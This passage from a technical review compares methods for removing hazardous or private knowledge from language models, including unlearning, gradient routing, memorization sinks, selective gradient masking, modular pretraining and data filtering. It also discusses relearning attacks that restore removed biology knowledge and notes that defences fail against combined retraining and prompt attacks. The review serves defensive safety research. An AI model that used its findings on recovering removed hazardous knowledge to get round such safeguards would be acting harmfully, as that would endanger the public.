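OracleGrad's precision is high largely because it could change only the right weights. If ties count as half, changing 83% of those weights and leaving the other 17% exactly as they were would give an AUC of 0.915. AlphaEdit's precision of 0.500 also partly reflects which parts of the model it edits. Suppose a method edits only layers containing a tenth of the planted weights. Even if it changed exactly the right weights there, the other nine-tenths would tie with the unedited weights outside the planted set, and the AUC would be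 only 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. But Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within the edited parts alone and found no improvement.

The planted weights are scattered at random, which is a bigger obstacle for methods that edit neurons. About 15% of the numbers in any value vector belong to the forget set, so a method that changes whole value vectors mostly changes the wrong weights, whichever neurons it picks. A low score on LACUNA therefore isn't evidence that a method would fail to find the right neurons if the content were stored neuron by neuron.

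For the relearning test, Boglioni and colleagues retrained each unlearned model on the details of other invented people, using small adapters in the last two layers. They then asked about each forgotten person 200 times and counted a leak if the right answer appeared even once. This measure is sensitive, since a model with a 1% chance of giving the right answer on each attempt would be counted as leaking 87% of the time. But the retraining was mild, since it affected only two layers.

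On email addresses, models treated with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked a large share of the forgotten data, SimNPO leaked less, and OracleGrad leaked least. Boglioni and colleagues take this as a sign that precise edits lead to real erasure. But on phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as OracleGrad did, with a precision of only 0.512 to 0.516. For licence numbers, the two methods leaked the details of exactly the same people. MemFlex, with a precision of 0.500, leaked no phone numbers on the 7B model.

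Some of the difference on email addresses may also come from guessing. An address often resembles its owner's name, so a model might guess it within 200 attempts without having memorised it, but it is very unlikely to guess a licence number.

The comparison also can't separate the effect of which weights were changed from the effect of the training objective, because only OracleGrad used Gradient Difference. The settings differed too. On the 1B model, OracleGrad gave the retain loss a fifth of the weight of the forget loss, compared with a three-hundredth for SimNPO, although the two forget losses aren't on the same scale. On the 7B model, SimNPO's learning rate was twice OracleGrad's. The obvious control is to run Gradient Difference on a random 15% of the other weights, and again on the whole model, but the paper and its appendices include neither run.

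It's also uncertain whether OracleGrad erased the data. After unlearning birth cities, both models predicted 0.0% of the tokens correctly. A model that had never read about these people would presumably get some right by guessing common cities and completing a city's name from its first part. Like SafeLLM's enormous perplexities, this score suggests that the models learned to avoid the answers.

### Does the right location help or not?

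Lee and colleagues found no benefit from training the vectors that held the content, while Boglioni and colleagues argue that precise edits make unlearning more robust. The two groups asked different questions, as the table shows.

| Study | Known location? | Same objective for each location? | Relearning test? | Benefit of the right location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | None found |
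| Boglioni and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Fewer leaks for email addresses, none for numbers compared with SimNPO |
| Guo and colleagues | Inferred from probes or patching | Yes | Yes | Large compared with output tracing, small compared with no selection |

The most important difference is probably the outcome they measured. Lee and colleagues measured outputs, so they couldn't distinguish cancelled content from removed content. A relearning test might reveal the difference, because retraining only has to weaken the cancelling change for cancelled content to return. Editing the right location could therefore make forgetting last longer without changing how much a model seems to forget.

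The unit of editing differed as well. Lee and colleagues trained whole value vectors, while LACUNA's planted weights are single numbers scattered over attention and feed-forward layers. Value vectors may be easier to compensate for, since one neuron's output can directly cancel another's. The planting also differed, because LACUNA mixed the personal data with billions of tokens of ordinary text, which gave the rest of the model a chance to adapt to it.

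The difference in objective could explain the whole disagreement. Lee and colleagues changed only the location, while OracleGrad differs from the other methods in both location and objective. Qian and colleagues' tests on LACUNA did use a shared objective. Those tests suggest that choosing weights well matters there, but not that the weights that hold the data are the right ones to choose.

One experiment on LACUNA's existing models could largely settle the question. It would run the same objective on the true 15% of weights, on several random selections of the same size that avoid them, and on the whole model. Each version would need its own learning rate, and training should stop when all versions match in how much they have forgotten and how much they have retained. In a similar test of image classifiers, Habbati and colleagues also held the excluded weights at their original values and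 reset the optimiser's momentum for them at every step, since leftover momentum can move weights that should stay fixed. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) applies the same principle to internal features. Its control removes the same features and changes only what is added back, using random values instead.

All versions would then take the relearning test, with every weight trainable and separate halves of the forget set used for retraining and testing. A model trained on the same ordinary text but never on the invented people would show how many answers come from guessing. If versions unlearned by training the true weights recovered clearly less of the forgotten content than those unlearned by training random weights, knowing the location would help to remove content. If both recovered the same amount, OracleGrad's advantage on email addresses would have come from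 its objective or settings.

The experiment should also use several objectives, including one that returns the weights to their pre-planting values, because training can make even the right weights suppress an answer. Boglioni and colleagues found that masks made of whole neurons and attention heads could store the personal data about as well as scattered weights. Repeating the experiment with those masks would show whether the result also holds for the units that tracing methods edit.

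## Can training decide in advance where content is stored?

Boglioni and colleagues knew which weights held the details of their invented people because they had masked the updates during training. Developers could use the same technique to remove harmful content. They would direct the content to chosen weights while the model learns it and delete those weights afterwards, instead of searching a finished model for it. Ordinary training doesn't separate content this way and may leave it in superposition.

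### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed the general method. They applied it to language models in three steps:

1. They add new, untrained neurons to some of the feed-forward layers.
2. They label the text they want the model to lose, then train the model from scratch on all the text. On labelled text, the new neurons learn normally, but the original neurons in those layers do not.
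3. They delete the new neurons and briefly train the rest of the model on harmless text to repair the damage.

The second step works by masking gradients. Let $m$ be a neuron's activation and $\alpha$ its mask for the current token. The model replaces $m$ with

$$\tilde m = \alpha m + (1-\alpha)\,\text{sg}(m),$$

where $\text{sg}(m)$ has the same value as $m$ but counts as a constant when training computes gradients. The value of $\tilde m$ is therefore still $m$, and the prediction doesn't change, but the gradient that flows back through the neuron is multiplied by $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 1$ the neuron learns normally, and with $\alpha = 0$ it gets no signal. A negative $\alpha$ reverses the signal, which pushes the neuron towards making the prediction worse.

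Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on 400,000 simple children's stories. The forget set was the 20% of stories that mention trees, forests or woodlands. They added 64 neurons to each of the five lowest layers and used masks as low as −0.75 on the original neurons in those layers. The mask was strongest for "tree" and weaker for "bird", while common words such as "the" trained every neuron normally.

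A control model had the same extra neurons and went through the same deletion and repair, but was trained without routing. Deleting its extra neurons hardly changed its predictions, so routing must have made those neurons matter in the routed model. Routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and routing more text made it worse still.

When every forget story was labelled, the model trained without those stories best withstood retraining on 64 of them. When some labels were missing, routing beat filtering out the labelled stories, both before and after retraining. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to an effect they call absorption, in which neurons designated to learn the unwanted text also provide much of the prediction for similar unlabelled text, leaving less for other neurons to learn.

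A toy example shows why this helps. Suppose predicting the unwanted text takes a total contribution of 1 from two neurons, both starting at 0. Neuron D is designated for deletion and neuron O is ordinary. Labelled examples train only D, and unlabelled examples train both equally. If one example in five has no label, O gets a fifth as much training as D, so O ends at about 0.17 and D at about 0.83. Deleting D leaves only 0.17. If the labelled examples are instead filtered out of the training data, the model learns only from the unlabelled ones. With enough of them it still reaches the full 1, and it has no designated neuron to delete.

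Similarly, when Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one number in the residual stream of a 303-million-parameter model, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that number.

The evidence from a larger model is weaker. Cloud and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model and routed 20 words related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text, but by 1.94 on general web text. The increase was larger on virology only after they had repaired the model on general text and then retrained it on two virology documents. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on virology and 0.03 above it on general text. Repairing any damaged model on general text would presumably help general text most, so part of this difference may come from the repair. They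 report the control without routing only for the small model.

### When the rest of the model relies on the deleted part

General text is probably damaged because the designated neurons in *Gradient Routing* stay switched on throughout training, so the other neurons can come to depend on them. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, found this when they used masked gradients to confine repeated text to particular neurons. The longer they trained the model, the more deleting those neurons worsened its predictions on new text. Even before the deletion, the model was worse than an ordinary one because the general neurons had learned nothing from the repeated text, much of which was useful.

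Their alternative trains a shared set of neurons on every text. In their small-scale tests, this set made up 70% of each feed-forward layer. The other 30% form a pool of "memorization sinks". Each document has an identification number that activates the same 30% of this pool every time the document appears in training. Updates from other documents keep weakening what the shared neurons have memorised, much as Eichin and colleagues observed in Pythia. The sinks are active less often and so lose less of what they have memorised. Memorised text therefore builds up in the sinks, while patterns common to many documents build up in the shared neurons. Because the active sinks vary between documents, the rest of the model can't come to depend on particular sinks.

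Ghosal and colleagues tested this with 100 children's stories, each repeated 128 times among 20,000 others. An ordinary model memorised the repeated stories almost perfectly. With the sinks removed, their model had about two-thirds the loss on those stories of a model that never memorised them, and it predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. In models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, removing the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between memorised and new text. Some memorised text must therefore remain in the shared neurons.

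The method doesn't require labels for harmful content, but it does require a way to identify a document when it is repeated. In the small-scale tests, it still worked when 10% of the repeats had the wrong identifying number, but much less well at 50%. Smaller models also lost more of their general ability than larger ones. Ghosal and colleagues did not test how quickly the memorised text could be relearned, and they left attempts to extract it to future work.

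### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed gradient routing in two ways. They point out that masking the gradient at a neuron's activation still lets text labelled as harmful change the matrix of value vectors. Their version, selective gradient masking, computes all the gradients for such text normally, then sets them to zero for every weight outside the designated part, so the text can't change those weights. They also switch the designated part off whenever the model trains on text labelled as harmless, which teaches the rest of the model to work without it. Text with an uncertain label trains the whole model normally. In each block, the designated part is 64 feed-forward neurons and one of the 32 attention heads.

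They first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. To measure how much Spanish leaked into the rest of the model, they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked, whereas all of it would leak with filtering. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 to 64 million parameters. But Spanish is an easy case because so many of its words never appear in English.

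Biology is harder to separate. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, where articles classed as biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only those articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Masking made the model worse at biology than either filter did, and the model kept more knowledge of the neighbouring subjects than it did with the strict filter. Masking also slowed the learning of everything else, by about as much as losing 5% to 6% of the training compute would.

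They then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia.

| How they removed biology | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

This retraining would teach biology to any model, so the fair comparison is with the filtered models, which took about as long to recover as the masked model. The masked model was also slightly weaker overall, which may have slowed its recovery. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training was stopped early to match its general ability, its recovery ended up matching the weak filter's.

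### Results at larger scale

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters with GRAM, a method that gives every feed-forward layer a small extra module for each sensitive subject. A company could switch on the virology module for a vaccine laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Text on a subject always trains that subject's module, but it sometimes also trains the rest of the model (half the time in the main experiments), so the separation relies partly on absorption.

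The compute ratio measures how much a model knows about a subject. It is the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss on that subject. A ratio of 0.6 means that the model does as well on the subject as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The table gives the ratios for a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, with four story topics to keep or remove. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set.

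| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models score 0.78 on topics left out of their training data, because most of the knowledge needed to predict a children's story is the same for every topic. GRAM comes very close to filtering on all four measures and needs one training run instead of filtering's five. Retraining almost completely reverses MaxEnt.

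The larger experiments covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every model size. Relative to an ordinary model, both methods removed more as the models grew. In an 800-million-parameter model with half the labels missing, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and they regard one of the 5-billion-parameter results, for the subject the model was meant to keep, as an anomaly. Their retraining test was also mild, using about half a million tokens per subject, while Shilov and colleagues needed tens of millions to restore biology knowledge. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether the separation survives the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

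*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up to the work on memorization sinks, aims for much finer control over where content is stored. According to Roland and colleagues, its method isolates many individual facts instead of a few broad subjects, at a single model size.

### Leaving the content out

If developers can label harmful text well enough to route it, they could instead leave it out. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance*, with models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, about 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. The filtered models did poorly on WMDP's biology questions and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text related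 to biological threats, over 10,000 steps, which was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed single words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. They also measured how much retraining it took to match an unfiltered model on medical text. Models trained with token removal needed 13 times as many retraining tokens as a model treated with the unlearning method RMU, and models trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many.

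That last figure is much less impressive than the document-filtering results in the other two studies. The subjects, filters and baselines all differ, so it's hard to say why. One possible reason is that medical remarks appear in all sorts of web pages, and a filter that judges whole documents lets many of them through.

With good labels, filtering removes content about as well as routing does and doesn't slow down the learning of everything else. Routing is more useful when many labels are missing, or when a developer wants versions of the model with and without the content from a single training run. But Rathi and Radford report that filtering can work even with a poor classifier, if the classifier errs on the side of removing too much and the developer can do more training.

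### Models that already exist

All of these methods require training a model from scratch, so they can't help with models that have already learned the content. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial exception for mixture-of-experts models. Each feed-forward layer in these models consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token.

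Their method, REX, first finds the experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for general text. It adds copies of these experts to the model and weakens the originals. Training then continues on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the copies. The model processes general text without the copies, so this text updates only the original experts. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts gradually fades because nothing reinforces it. Finally, Jin and colleagues delete the copies and use a light version of RMU to remove the remaining hazardous knowledge.

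In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is far larger than the models trained from scratch, deleting the added experts lowered accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. Ordinary further training on 250 million tokens then raised biology accuracy from 32.4% to 42.8%. After the best of nine unlearning methods, the same training raised it from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

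However, in Jin and colleagues' procedure, the developer puts the added experts back for this further training, so they can absorb hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model, and deletes them again before release. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have these experts, so these figures may be weak evidence of how well it would resist deliberate retraining. The method also doesn't put all the hazardous knowledge in the added experts, where the developer can delete it. It relies on forgetting and on RMU to deal with whatever the original experts, attention layers and other shared weights contain.

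### What removal cannot reach

Someone has to choose the harmful category before training and find examples of it. Absorption makes up for missing labels within a category, but it can't create a module for a danger nobody thought of. Labelling is also imprecise. Shilov and colleagues note that the biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant.

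A model may also infer the missing content from its remaining knowledge. Cloud and colleagues give the example of biological weapons, which depend largely on knowledge from ordinary biology. Filtering out only weapons documents might leave a model able to reconstruct their content, while filtering out all of biology would make it useless for biologists. The Wikipedia experiment shows a mild form of this inference, since models trained on medicine and chemistry articles were better at predicting biology articles than models that were not. Deleting weights has the same limitation, which probably matters more for models that reason well. These studies mostly measured how well models predict text or answer short questions, so they wouldn't show whether a model could derive a dangerous procedure step by step.

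Removal also does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use hazardous information supplied this way, for instance through a search tool. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of models treated with selective gradient masking. Training the model to scramble its internal vectors on harmful text helped against this in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. But none of the defences they tried, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the missing information in the prompt.
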